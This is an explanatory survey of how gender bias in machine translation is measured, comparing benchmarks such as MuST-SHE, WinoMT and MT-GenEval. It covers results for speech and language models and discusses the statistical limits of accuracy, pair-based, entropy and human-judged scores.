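In 2023, accuracy on women's words about themselves ranged from 10.5% to 50%. GPT-4 had the lowest accuracy for women, compared with 96% for men, although it was about as accurate as the other systems when the sentence had a gender cue.

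For 2024, Savoldi and colleagues reported "reasonable and comparable performance" on feminine and masculine forms when the context shows the gender, and a preference for the masculine when it doesn't. Overall accuracy averaged 79.6% for feminine words and 80.8% for masculine ones. Several features of the test help explain why these figures are so close.

Only 46 of the 200 segments have speakers talking about themselves, and these contain 35 of the 156 feminine words and 38 of the 193 masculine ones. Such segments are rare in German because its verbs and many of its adjectives don't change with the speaker's gender. "Ich bin gegangen" ("I went") is the same for a man and a woman. In the Italian and French sets of MuST-SHE, about half of the segments or slightly more are of this kind. If segments about the speaker counted as much as the others in German, the 2024 averages would be 67.6% for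 feminine words and 80.2% for masculine ones, widening the gap from 1 point to nearly 13.

Accuracy on men was surprisingly low in sentences with a cue. Systems that default to the masculine are unlikely to have turned about a fifth of the men whom a sentence calls "he" into women. Stray matches are a likelier cause, especially with the German article "die", which is used with all feminine nouns and all plurals in the nominative and accusative. A stray "die" can count as a swap in a masculine segment and as a correct match in a feminine one. In one segment the speaker visits a male manager, and the annotated pair for the article is "den"/"die". If a system writes "dem Filialleiter einen Besuch abstatten" ("pay the manager a visit"), "dem" matches neither form, and any "die" elsewhere in the sentence could count as a swap. Sentences such as "Ich bin Journalist" ("I am a journalist") have no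 article, which may be why men scored higher on them in 2023.

The samples are also small. One team's main system scored 39% on women's words about themselves, which is 9 correct out of 23, so each word changes the score by more than four percentage points. Savoldi and colleagues warn that equal scores on so small a set can't establish that a system is unbiased. For the same reason, the rise from 23% to 49% between the two competitions is weak evidence of progress.

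### Language models with and without instructions

The instructions given to a language model can state a person's gender. *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. For the MuST-SHE segments in which speakers talk about themselves, the instruction gave the speaker's gender. For the MT-GenEval segments with an earlier sentence, it named the person and specified "he/him" or "she/her". The table shows gender accuracy without and with the instruction.

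| Test and model | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuST-SHE, all speakers, Llama 2 | 54.8% → 94.9% | 54.3% → 94.0% | 54.1% → 89.8% |
| MuST-SHE, all speakers, ChatGPT 3.5 | 54.0% → 96.5% | 56.7% → 95.3% | 51.9% → 94.4% |
| MT-GenEval, women only, Llama 2 | 67.9% → 78.6% | 55.7% → 70.0% | 49.5% → 62.0% |
| MT-GenEval, women only, ChatGPT 3.5 | 86.2% → 94.4% | 81.4% → 89.7% | 68.7% → 81.2% |

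Without instructions, the MuST-SHE scores were close to the 50% that a system with no evidence of gender would score. One sentence about the speaker raised them to 90% or more. NLLB-200, a smaller translation model, improved less, from 52–54% to 72–78%, when Lee and colleagues put "MALE:" or "FEMALE:" before the text.

In MT-GenEval, the models were given the preceding sentence and often used it. Accuracy for men was at least 97% throughout, and ChatGPT gave most women the correct gender even without being told it. These scores leave out unmatched words, so they are not comparable with the judges' verdicts on the 2022 commercial systems. In Italian, ChatGPT's term coverage was only 59%. In another test, Lee and colleagues found lower accuracy among unmatched outputs, and they warn that such scores may slightly overstate how well a system does.

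Instructions work less well when a sentence mentions several people. On GATE, a set of sentences with up to three people of unknown gender, the models used masculine forms about nine times out of ten without instructions. When told which gender to use, ChatGPT used the correct gender for more than 95% of the men, and for 92% of the women in Spanish, 81% in French and 78% in Italian. When a sentence had two people of different genders, accuracy on women was up to 24 percentage points lower than when both were women.

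Telling a model which gender to give one person in a translation can also change the gender it gives another. Each WinoMT sentence has two people, and a pronoun shows the gender of only one. When Lee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to give the other person the opposite gender in Spanish, its accuracy on that person rose from 41.6% to 93.9%, but its accuracy on the person with the pronoun fell from 62.4% to 39.2%. When the prompt stated both genders, the accuracies were 91.1% and 84.3%, respectively.

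These methods require someone to know the genders and type them in. When the text indicates a person's gender, the model can infer it before translating. Lee and colleagues gave ChatGPT examples that state the person's gender before giving the translation, and its accuracy on women in the Italian MT-GenEval segments rose from 68.7% to 76.3%. It reached 81.2% when the prompt stated the gender.

Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024), in *The power of Prompts*, tried to reduce bias without stating anyone's gender. They first compared small language models with translation systems on translating English into Catalan and Spanish. On the MuST-SHE segments with a cue, accuracy ranged from 84% to 96%. In Spanish, Google Translate scored 95.1% and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 91.0%. Where the text had no cue, every system used masculine forms about 75% to 94% of the time, and used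 feminine forms mostly for jobs that people associate with women.

They then tried seven prompts on the Llama chat model. Telling the model about gender bias, with MuST-SHE translations as examples, did not help overall. Accuracy on WinoMT rose by half a point in Catalan and fell by nearly three in Spanish. The best prompt had five invented examples with short reasoning steps that linked the pronoun to the right person. It raised WinoMT accuracy from 46.4% to 58.8% in Catalan and from 53.3% to 65.0% in Spanish, and slightly lowered translation quality. But the invented examples had the same structure as WinoMT's sentences. On the more varied MuST-SHE segments, where accuracy was already about 90%, the same prompt added 0.3 points in Catalan and 1.0 in Spanish.

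### Which models the scores describe

Published tests of gender translation lag well behind new models. ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 2 date from 2023, yet *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (November 2026) studies translation models based on Llama 2 and Google's Gemma 2, with 7 and 9 billion parameters respectively, partly because of limited computing power. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 6 speech language models with 16 other systems, but tested gender translation with a spoken version of WinoMT, which has no swapped references and puts the gender cue in the words instead of the voice.

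The newest general-purpose models tested in any of these studies are OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, all from 2025. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, tested them, along with smaller language models and translation services such as Google Translate, on two new benchmarks for Basque. The scores in these studies may not hold for newer models.

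Basque has no grammatical gender, and its pronouns are the same for women and men. The first benchmark, WinoMTeus, has 1,827 Basque sentences about people in various jobs, for translation into Spanish and French. The sentences don't indicate these people's gender, so there is no correct reference and swaps cannot be counted. Murillo and colleagues instead compared the share of masculine and feminine forms for each job with employment figures for the Basque Country.

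Every system favoured the masculine. The excess was largest for housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women. The systems used the masculine for more than 80% of them, about 24 times as often as the employment figures would imply. Nurse was the only job that several systems put in the feminine slightly more often than the figures would justify.

Murillo and colleagues also calculated how closely each system's gender shares followed the employment figures across jobs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, GPT-5 scored 0.49 in Spanish, the highest of all, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.19. A system with a high score can still have a strong masculine default. One that made 95% of engineers and 80% of nurses masculine would rank the two jobs in the same order as the employment figures, even though most nurses are women.

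The second benchmark, FLORES+Gender, tests the reverse direction, into Basque, with 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences, each in a masculine and a feminine version. Murillo and colleagues compared the quality of the two sets of translations, as Currey and colleagues had done, but used chrF++, a score based mainly on matching runs of letters. When translating from Spanish, no system's scores for the two versions differed by more than half a point out of 100. When translating from English, the largest difference was 1.5 points, in favour of the feminine version.

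These differences are far smaller than the 9.6 BLEU point gap in the 2022 test, though the systems, languages and scores were not the same. Basque has no gendered endings for a system to get wrong, so the comparison suggests that much of the 2022 gap came from the gendered words themselves.

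## What linguists find in the outputs

Researchers calculate gender accuracy only from words that a system produces in one of the two listed forms, and the early speech systems often produced neither. Term coverage, the share of annotated words produced in either form, ranged from 50% to 64% in Gaido and colleagues' 2020 experiments and from 53% to 72% in Savoldi and colleagues' 2022 study. Better systems have higher coverage, with 69% to 80% for the commercial products that Piazzolla and colleagues tested and 67% to 77% for the German systems of 2023, but between a fifth and a third of the annotated words are still not scored for gender.

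*Gender Lost In Translation* (2023), a study of translation between Italian and French, gives an example in which a woman says that she felt judged. The French output has "condamnée" (condemned), which is clearly feminine but goes unscored because the references have "jugée" and "jugé". Only a reader can tell whether such unmatched words have the right gender as often as the matched ones do.

### Reading the unmatched words

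Gaido and colleagues read the same 100 segments in the Italian and French output of three of their systems. About a third of the unmatched cases were wrong translations. All three French systems, for example, translated "When I was a kid" as "Quand j'ai été tuée" ("When I was killed"). The rest were fluent and had the right meaning. Some of these did not mark gender. Where the Italian reference has "paralizzata" for a woman paralyzed in a skiing accident, the systems produced "mi paralizzò" ("it paralyzed me"), which is the same for a man.

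Other translations used a synonym of the reference word. For a woman who says "I was elected", the reference has "eletta". The system without information about the speaker wrote the masculine "eletto", which counts as a swap. The two systems that received her gender wrote "selezionata" (selected), which is feminine but got no credit because it didn't match the reference. Gaido and colleagues conclude that many of the unmatched words are further evidence that the gender information helped. They did not count how many synonyms had the right gender and how many the wrong one, so we can't tell from their check whether the accuracy figures are too high or too low.

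In the 2022 study, linguists read every unmatched word in the output of two small speech translation systems, one that built its translations from word pieces and one that built them from single characters. Each system had 6,031 annotated words to translate across Spanish, French and Italian. About 42% were unmatched, for a total of more than 5,000 cases across the two systems. The linguists sorted these into five groups.

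| Group | English | Reference | System output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation error | Robert became fearful and withdrawn | Robert divenne timoroso e riservato | Robert diventò timore e con John ("became fear and with John") |
| Acceptable omission | He was an artist | C'était un artiste | C'était artiste |
| Other wording, correct gender | These girls are so excited | emocionadas | entusiasmadas |
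| Other wording, wrong gender | Mom became manager | venne messa a capo | diventò capo |
| Other wording, no gender | I felt really good | Je me suis senti | Je me sentais |

The word-piece system made more translation errors than the character system, despite its higher BLEU score. The character system more often produced another acceptable wording, either in the right gender or with no gender marking.

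Both systems produced a considerable number of genderless translations, mostly involving verbs. The French compound past "je me suis senti" needs a feminine "sentie" for a woman, but the imperfect "je me sentais" is the same for everyone, so a system can avoid misgendering a woman by choosing another tense. Having this choice also explains why verbs had the lowest coverage of any word type, down to about 32%. Nouns and adjectives were genderless less often, mainly when a system used a synonym with a single form, such as the Spanish "feliz" for "contento" or "contenta" (happy). Comparing correct and swapped references does not reward genderless translations, though some later benchmarks do.

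Some of the verdicts are debatable. The linguists counted "diventò capo" as the wrong gender, but Italians commonly use "capo" (boss) for women too, so another judge might have put it in the genderless group.

### Which words go wrong

Savoldi and colleagues also tested a large system, trained on about five times as much data as the small ones. Averaged over the three systems and three languages, gender accuracy was 53.1% on feminine words and 81.3% on masculine words. The large system's advantage came mostly from masculine forms. In French, it beat the character system by ten BLEU points (34.3 against 24.2) and by five percentage points in accuracy on masculine words, but both systems scored about 57% on feminine words.

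In the averages for the two small systems, the masculine default affects some word types more than others. Each average covers six results, one for each combination of system and language.

| Word type | Feminine accuracy | Masculine accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 27% | 92% | 65 points |
| Verbs | 59% | 84% | 25 points |
| Pronouns | 59% | 79% | 21 points |
| Articles | 51% | 71% | 20 points |
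| Limiting adjectives | 64% | 83% | 20 points |
| Descriptive adjectives | 61% | 80% | 19 points |

For nouns, the gap was at least 52 points in all six results and reached 77 points in French. The gaps for the other word types are similar to one another, though stray matches probably make the gap for articles look smaller than it is. The figures for pronouns are the least reliable because the Italian test set has only 48 pronouns.

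About 70% of the nouns in MuST-SHE name occupations, and Savoldi and colleagues suspect that the systems rely on associations between jobs and gender. They ruled out a simple effect of word frequency, because feminine nouns were not consistently the rarest feminine words in the test, and the ratio of feminine to masculine nouns in the training data was not especially low.

The errors that Fucci and colleagues collected in 2025 fit this suspicion. Some translations came out masculine although the probe had identified a woman. In one, a speaker describes herself as a democratic citizen and a bridge builder, and the Spanish output has the feminine "ciudadana democrática" but then the masculine "un constructor de puente". In another, a speaker says she was a goalkeeper, which became "un gardien" in French. But occupations don't explain all the errors. When a man says that a woman wanted to know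 him as an adult, the Spanish output has the feminine "adulta", possibly because of the woman mentioned just before.

### One choice of gender, several words

The references contain 420 agreement chains in Spanish, 293 in French and 421 in Italian. A chain may be a noun with its articles and adjectives, a compound verb such as "stata attratta" ("been attracted"), or a verb such as "become" with the noun that follows it. Savoldi and colleagues' automatic check found almost no chains that mixed genders, but it could score only 30–50% of the chains, so the linguists read the remaining 1,200 or so. They found three more that mixed genders, all in French.

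One of the mixed phrases was "cette inventeur", with a feminine "this" and a masculine "inventor". More of them involved verbs like "become", as in the Italian "è diventata un veterinario" ("she became a vet"), where "became" is feminine and "a vet" is masculine. The grammar is looser with these verbs, and a French speaker can correctly say of a woman "elle est devenue un canard" ("she became a duck"), even though "canard" is a masculine noun.

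The linguists then checked agreement over longer distances, in 150 sentences where the subject and its verb or complement show gender. The two systems broke agreement in four of the 300 translations. In one, a nurse pulls premature babies out of their incubators, "desperate to get them to safety". The Spanish adjective is "desesperados", masculine and plural, because it agrees with the incubators next to it and not with the nurse.

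Words about the same person are less tightly linked when they are in separate phrases. For example, an Italian system called a woman "ricercatrice" (feminine) and then "professore" (masculine), and Gaido and colleagues found the same split in French. A system therefore usually makes one choice of gender in a phrase but can make several in a sentence.

The chains show roughly how much a word count overstates the number of independent choices. Each chain has at least two gender-marked words, so the 2,026 annotated Italian words contain at most 1,605 independent choices. The real number is lower because many chains are longer and subjects also agree with their verbs.

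Chance variation can be much larger when words in the same phrase share a gender. If 100 words form 25 phrases of four words each, a system that chooses each phrase's gender at random would score between 30% and 70% in about 95% of tests, compared with 40% to 60% for 100 independent words. Researchers can still count words and estimate the uncertainty correctly if they repeatedly draw whole segments at random from the test set and recalculate the score each time.

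Counting phrases instead of words also changes the size of the bias. The table gives gender accuracy for the two small systems.

| Language and system | Feminine words | Feminine phrases | Masculine words | Masculine phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, word pieces | 46% | 34% | 80% | 96% |
| Spanish, characters | 53% | 42% | 80% | 97% |
| French, word pieces | 50% | 54% | 78% | 79% |
| French, characters | 58% | 58% | 78% | 89% |
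| Italian, word pieces | 52% | 47% | 80% | 89% |
| Italian, characters | 57% | 54% | 84% | 97% |

The average gap between masculine and feminine accuracy is 27 points for words and 43 points for phrases. Stray matches could account for much of the difference between these gaps, because they rarely complete a whole phrase. Many phrases also contain a noun, the word type with the strongest masculine default, and the phrases a system reproduces exactly may not be typical of the rest. The phrase figures suggest that word counts understate the masculine default, though they aren't necessarily more accurate.

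### Whether the unmatched words change the score

Savoldi and colleagues report that their hand check led to the same conclusions as the automatic accuracy scores, which they take as confirmation that the scores are reliable. Fucci and colleagues published figures from their check, in which one of them read the Italian words that did not match the reference translation. The words came from the output of three speech translation systems, in segments where speakers talk about themselves. Between 43% and 65% of these unmatched words had a gender that a reader could judge. Some were synonyms, such as "stupito" for "stupefatto" (both mean amazed). Others were mistranslations that still referred to the speaker. For a woman who says she is exhausted and numb, SeamlessM4T wrote "esausta" (feminine) and then "sordo", which is masculine and means deaf. The remaining unmatched words avoided gender,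 for instance "assicurarmi" ("to make sure") where the reference has "essere sicuro" ("to be sure").

Adding the judged words raised coverage from 55–65% to 70–78% and changed no accuracy figure by more than 2.9 points. This is reassuring, but the added words are only about a fifth of the new total, so accuracy on them could differ from accuracy on the matched words by more than 2.9 points. The published percentages allow a rough estimate of accuracy on the added words alone.

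| System and speakers | Matched words | Added words (estimate) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T, women | 13% | 10% | 13% |
| SeamlessM4T, men | 91% | close to 100% | 94% |
| ZeroSwot, women | 46% | 45% | 46% |
| ZeroSwot, men | 78% | 91% | 81% |
| Older direct system, women | 76% | 86% | 79% |
| Older direct system, men | 94% | 98% | 95% |

The three systems rank in the same order for women on the added words as on the matched words. The percentages for the added words are also further from 50% in every row, though only barely for ZeroSwot's women. Stray matches would produce this difference, because they pull automatic scores towards 50% and a human reader doesn't make them. On this evidence, the automatic score is reliable for comparing systems but slightly understates how consistently each one chooses a gender. However, the evidence comes from one reader and one language,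 and Lee and colleagues found lower accuracy among unmatched outputs when they tested language models.

Even after the hand check, 22% to 30% of the annotated words had no judgeable gender in the output. Accuracy leaves these words out, so it measures how often a system chooses correctly when it shows a gender, not how often it misgenders someone. Of every 100 annotated words about women, SeamlessM4T made about 62 masculine and 9 feminine, and 29 showed no gender. Its accuracy was therefore 13%, which might wrongly suggest that 87 of every 100 words came out masculine.

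Whether unmatched words resemble matched ones depends on the target language. In 2023 Savoldi and colleagues tested translation from German into English with 162 sentences, each of which allows an inclusive English term such as "police officer" or a gendered one such as "policeman". They scored 13 systems by matching these terms and then read the words that matched neither. Most were inclusive, because English has few gendered nouns. A system might write "entrepreneur", for example, where the list has "business person" and "businessman".

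Leaving out the unmatched words therefore penalized systems with a varied vocabulary. One system, AIRC, had 46% of its terms unmatched. It ranked seventh on the matched terms alone, with 38% accuracy, but third when people judged all the terms, with 59%. Counting every unmatched term as acceptable, as MT-GenEval's rule does, produced a ranking closer to the human one. Its rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.98, compared with 0.93 for accuracy on matched terms.

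### The program against human judges

MT-GenEval's rule agreed with the translators whom Currey and colleagues consulted at F-scores of 0.80 to 0.89, which is better than a program that passes every output would do. The published agreement between the two translators also gives an estimate of how well a second person would do. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If both translators accept a share p of the outputs, the F-score of one measured against the other is approximately

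F = 1 − (1 − alpha) × (1 − p)

The table assumes that the published F-scores refer to accepted outputs.

| Target language | Passing everything | MT-GenEval's rule | A second translator (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| French | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Portuguese | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Russian | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Italian | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
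| German | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Hindi | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

In six languages, the rule scores about halfway or further from the result of passing everything to that of a second translator. In Hindi, where it does worst, the translators' disagreement (alpha 0.70) accounts for only part of the shortfall. In German they agreed almost perfectly (0.96), so the shortfall must come from the rule itself. Possible causes include unlisted case endings and synonyms. Currey and colleagues warn that the rule may be unreliable when a system uses a gendered word that isn't in the reference.

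Alpha understates how often the judges agreed about the human reference translations. It was only 0.25 in French and Hindi and 0.16 in Russian, but nearly all the references were correct, and alpha falls sharply when almost every item gets the same verdict. If one judge rejects 10 of 600 references, the other rejects 40, and 7 of those are the same, they agree on 94% of the references, but alpha is only 0.25. The low values show that the judges disagreed about which few references were wrong. They are little evidence of how reliable the judges' verdicts were on machine output, where alpha was 0.82 in French and 0.77 in Russian.

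People agree well on gender when the question is simple. For *EuroGEST* (2025), a test of gender stereotypes in language models, expert translators labeled sentences as neutral, masculine or feminine. In the 15 languages with two translators each, they disagreed on only 3% of sentences, and their average kappa, a measure similar to alpha, was 0.81. Judging overall translation quality is harder. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that agreement between human annotators varies widely with the rating scheme, the language pair and the type of text, and is often low. MT-GenEval's question is between the two in difficulty, because the judge has to find the person in an earlier sentence before deciding whether the gender is right.

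### Tagging people instead of matching words

Under the ConGA guidelines of Rescigno and colleagues, a linguist reads the output and tags whatever gender it shows, which avoids the problem of unmatched words. The linguist marks each mention of a person in the English text as feminine, masculine or ambiguous, but tags only words with a visible gender in the Italian translation. Each tag also has a number that identifies the person, so the English "they" and the Italian "sposate" (married) are linked if they refer to the same women.

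A program then compares the tags for each person. It records a match if the gender is the same in both languages, and an error if a man became a woman or a woman became a man. If the translation gave a gender to someone whose gender was ambiguous in the source, the program records what the guidelines call a bias.

| Outcome | TowerLLM | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine in both languages | 173 | 165 |
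| Feminine in both languages | 104 | 88 |
| Masculine became feminine | 0 | 2 |
| Feminine became masculine | 8 | 25 |

Based on these counts, TowerLLM's gender accuracy on people whose gender is clear in English was 93% for women and 100% for men, and mBART's was 78% and 99%. Rescigno and colleagues instead report precision and recall, which are far lower. TowerLLM's recall on feminine tags was 35%, because every English tag without an Italian counterpart counts as a failure, and many of those tags are on pronouns that Italian normally leaves out. Its precision on masculine tags was 32%, partly because a masculine form for an ambiguous person counts as incorrect, although the guidelines accept such translations. Neither figure measures the share of people whose gender the system got right.

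Numbering people allows each person to be counted once, which would solve the problem of linked words, but systems don't always give a person a single gender. One English sentence is about women who had to leave work when they got married because their husbands wouldn't let them work. Both systems wrote the feminine "sposate" (married) and then the masculine "li" (them). In another sentence, someone says "you're still dry, you're just being nice", and TowerLLM made the same person feminine in "asciutta" (dry) and masculine in "bravo" (nice). A count of people needs a rule for these cases, while a count of phrases records one feminine and one masculine.

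The method takes more work than matching strings because someone has to tag the output of every new system. One trained linguist did all the tagging for the two systems, and Rescigno and colleagues do not report how often a second annotator would have chosen the same tags.

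## Measures that do not match words against a reference

Several measures require neither swapped references nor hand-tagged output. In some, a program identifies the gender of the noun the system produced. In others, researchers compare translations of near-identical sentences, sample many translations of one sentence, or have a second model grade the output.

### Reading the gender of one noun

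WinoMT, a set of 3,888 sentences released by Stanovsky and colleagues in 2019, requires no human translations. Each sentence mentions people by their roles and has a pronoun that refers to one of them, as in "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen". After the system translates the sentences, an alignment program learns which English and foreign words tend to occur together and finds the word that translates "baker". A grammatical analyser then identifies that word's gender. Google Translate translated "the baker" as "el panadero", a male baker, which counts as an error.

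The analyser can handle a synonym for "baker", because it can read the gender of any noun it knows. Ambiguous forms are harder, such as the Hebrew words for a male and a female baker, which are spelled the same, and the French and Italian article "l'", which goes with both genders. To see how much this matters, Stanovsky and colleagues had two native speakers label 100 translations for each combination of system and language. The program agreed with 87% of their labels, and the speakers agreed with each other 90% of the time.

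WinoMT has three scores. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the noun has the right gender. The gender gap is the F1 score for men minus the F1 score for women. F1 combines precision with the share of people of that gender whom the system got right. The stereotype gap compares sentences that fit a stereotype, such as those about female nurses, with sentences that contradict it. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) points out that a large negative gap is as undesirable as a large positive one.

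| System and language, 2019 | Accuracy | Gender gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Translator, German | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Google Translate, French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Google Translate, Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| SYSTRAN, Italian | 38.9% | 47.5 | 9.4 |

The two gaps distinguish a masculine default from stereotyping. Microsoft's German system did equally well on men and women overall, but far better when the job fitted the stereotype. SYSTRAN's Italian results are closer to those of a system that always uses the masculine, which would have no stereotype gap.

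The accuracy column needs some care because in 240 of the sentences the pronoun leaves the person's gender open. Counting all 240 as wrong exactly reproduces the Italian accuracies that Manna and colleagues published in 2026. Scored this way, a perfect system would get about 94%, and one that always writes the masculine would get 47%. The program also records an error when it can't detect a gender, which happened in 9% to 13% of the Italian sentences for the three language models in that study. Such errors help explain why all four commercial systems of 2019 scored between 39% and 42% in Italian, below the always-masculine system.

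Sant and colleagues ran the same systems on WinoMT and MuST-SHE, and on both tests the general-purpose language models were more biased than the dedicated translation systems. Accuracy was between 46% and 71% on WinoMT, compared with 84% to 96% on the MuST-SHE segments that contain a cue. WinoMT is harder because a system has to work out which person the pronoun refers to and often has to go against a stereotype. WinoMT also counts missing genders as errors. On its Spanish sentences, Google Translate had a gender gap of 2.2 points but a stereotype gap of 24.3, which can't be found by counting swaps without stereotype labels.

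### Pairs that differ in one pronoun

*From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* reproduces two Italian translations that ChatGPT made on 26 July 2026. The source sentences were "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room" and the same sentence with "she" in place of "he". Both translations render "the housekeeper" as "la governante", which is feminine. WinoMT would count the "she" translation as correct and the "he" translation as an error, although the pronoun did not change the noun.

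In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter score, minimal pair accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if both translations have the right gender. MT-GenEval applies the same rule to its reversed sentences, but it uses references to do so. The translation models they tested ignored the pronoun in most cases and followed the stereotype. When the pronoun contradicted the stereotype, the models followed "he" more consistently than "she".

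In 2026 Manna and colleagues applied the score to decoder-only models, which process the source and the translation as one continuous text, as chatbots do. They tested Meta's Llama 2 and two versions of it adapted for translation, TowerBase and TowerInstruct, and compared them with three older translation models.

The published figures can also be used to estimate how the failed pairs went wrong. If a system is right on 80% of the "he" sentences and gets both sentences right in 13% of pairs, then in 67% of pairs only the "he" translation was right. The last three columns give such estimates for English to Italian.

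| System | WinoMT accuracy | Both right | Only "he" right | Only "she" right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 6.1% | 62% | 16% | 16% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 12.3% | 64% | 13% | 11% |
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 13.1% | 67% | 12% | 8% |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 30.2% | 49% | 13% | 8% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 36.7% | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| mBART | 60.9% | 38.5% | 44% | 10% | 8% |

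Llama 2 gave about 80% of the men the right gender, but in five out of six of those cases it failed to use the feminine for the woman in the same pair. Those successes are no evidence that it used the pronoun, yet ordinary accuracy counts them all as correct. The six systems still rank in the same order by accuracy and by minimal pair accuracy, so minimal pair accuracy, the stricter score, is more useful for diagnosis than for choosing a system.

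Among the pairs that Llama 2 got right, 73% involved jobs that people associate with women. This is because a system with a masculine default usually gets the "he" sentence right, so getting the pair right depends on the "she" sentence, and Llama 2 seldom used the feminine for jobs associated with men. It never wrote "la meccanica" for a female mechanic. TowerInstruct's correct pairs were split almost evenly between the two kinds of job.

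### The default when there is no cue

A system's errors could come from ignoring the pronoun or from a strong default to one gender, and pair accuracy doesn't measure the default. Manna and colleagues therefore replaced "he" and "she" in WinoMT with "they", adjusted the verbs, and recorded how often the translated job title was masculine. They call this share the Prior Bias and calculate it only over translations in which the program detects a gender, without counting any answer as wrong. In Italian, the Prior Bias was 85% for Llama 2 and 75% for TowerInstruct.

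Those results suggested that training a model to follow translation instructions strengthens its use of the cue and weakens its default. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* extended the test to four languages and to models based on Google's Gemma 2, and found that one effect can occur without the other. These are the Spanish results.

| Model | Minimal pair accuracy | Masculine share with "they" |
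|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16.4% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct (from Llama 2) | 43.6% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 20.4% | 87.4% |
| GemmaX2 (from Gemma 2) | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| TowerPlus (from Gemma 2) | 87.0% | 92.8% |

In all four languages, TowerPlus followed the pronoun most reliably and also had the strongest masculine default. It uses the masculine for almost everyone unless something in the sentence indicates otherwise, in which case it usually adjusts. A high share of masculine translations on ambiguous sentences is therefore poor evidence that a system will misgender a woman whom the text calls "she".

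The study also tested this explanation inside the models. An attention head is a component that controls how much each earlier word affects the next one. The researchers ranked the heads by how strongly each linked the job title to the pronoun, switched off the highest-ranked ones, and checked whether the model still preferred the right article, such as "il" or "la". They used only pairs that the model had translated correctly.

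In TowerInstruct's Italian translations, switching off 4 of the 1,024 heads changed the preferred article from feminine to masculine in 74% of the "she" sentences, and from masculine to feminine in about 10% of the "he" sentences. In TowerPlus, switching off 7 of 672 heads did so in 27% and 0.6% of the sentences, respectively. Switching off randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The models thus need a gender cue to choose a feminine form but can produce a masculine one without it, as also happened when Conti and colleagues hid parts of a recording. The heads were chosen by their direct link to the pronoun, so the experiment can't rule out other routes for the same information.

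The Prior Bias agrees well with counts on natural sentences. It ranges from 69% to 93% masculine across the models and languages, and Sant and colleagues found 75% to 94% on MuST-SHE segments without a cue.

### Whether a model is suitably uncertain

The Prior Bias uses one translation per sentence, so a model that assigns equal probability to both genders can look the same as one that assigns none to the feminine. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* instead samples 128 translations of each sentence from the model's probabilities and measures how much they vary.

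The measure of variation is entropy, the average surprise of an outcome. If a share p of the 128 translations is feminine, the entropy of the gender is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Gender entropy is 0 if all the translations have the same gender and 1 if they split evenly. With 43 feminine translations out of 128, it is 0.92. The study relies mainly on a broader version, which calculates the surprise of each translation from how similar it is to the others. This version can also detect gender marked outside the noun. One Russian model always used a masculine noun for a female courier, but its verbs were sometimes masculine and sometimes feminine. Its gender entropy was 0, but it scored 0.65 on the broader version.

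An unbiased model should meet three conditions. When the gender is clear, the right form should be less surprising than the wrong one. Stereotypes and similar cues should not change the entropy. And the entropy should be higher when the gender is open than when it is clear, which the study measures as

ΔH = (H_clear − H_ambiguous) / average of the two

so a good model has a negative ΔH.

The study applied these conditions to two translation models, OPUS-MT and Meta's M2M100, and to a version of OPUS-MT with a correction for gender bias, in four languages. On clear sentences, the surprise measure and WinoMT accuracy ranked the twelve combinations of model and language similarly (a rank correlation of −0.78, negative because low surprise goes with high accuracy). On ambiguous sentences, however, all the Spanish and French models had a positive ΔH, meaning their output varied less when the gender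 was open. Most of the Ukrainian and Russian models had the desired negative ΔH, although they translated less well.

The sentence "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair" shows how this happens. With "she", 43 of OPUS-MT's 128 Spanish translations had a female mechanic. With "they", every translation had a male mechanic. The entropy was 1.64 with "she", 0.75 with "he" and 0.74 with "they". The model treated an unknown gender like a masculine one, and its entropy rose only when the sentence contradicted its masculine default.

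Entropy doesn't show which gender a model favours. After the correction, the Ukrainian model made all 128 mechanics women, both for "she" and for "they". The low entropy for "they" correctly indicates a new bias, but it would be just as low if all 128 were men. The broader version also registers variation unrelated to gender. For example, "they" can be singular or plural, and a weak model that alternates between the two would appear suitably uncertain, which may explain some of the good Russian and Ukrainian values. The method also requires repeated sampling from the model, while users of a translation service normally see one translation.

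### Models that grade translations

Quality estimation metrics are models that learn from human ratings to score a translation using only the source sentence and the translation. Developers use them to select training data and to choose among candidate translations, so a metric that scores one gender higher could affect the translation systems they build.

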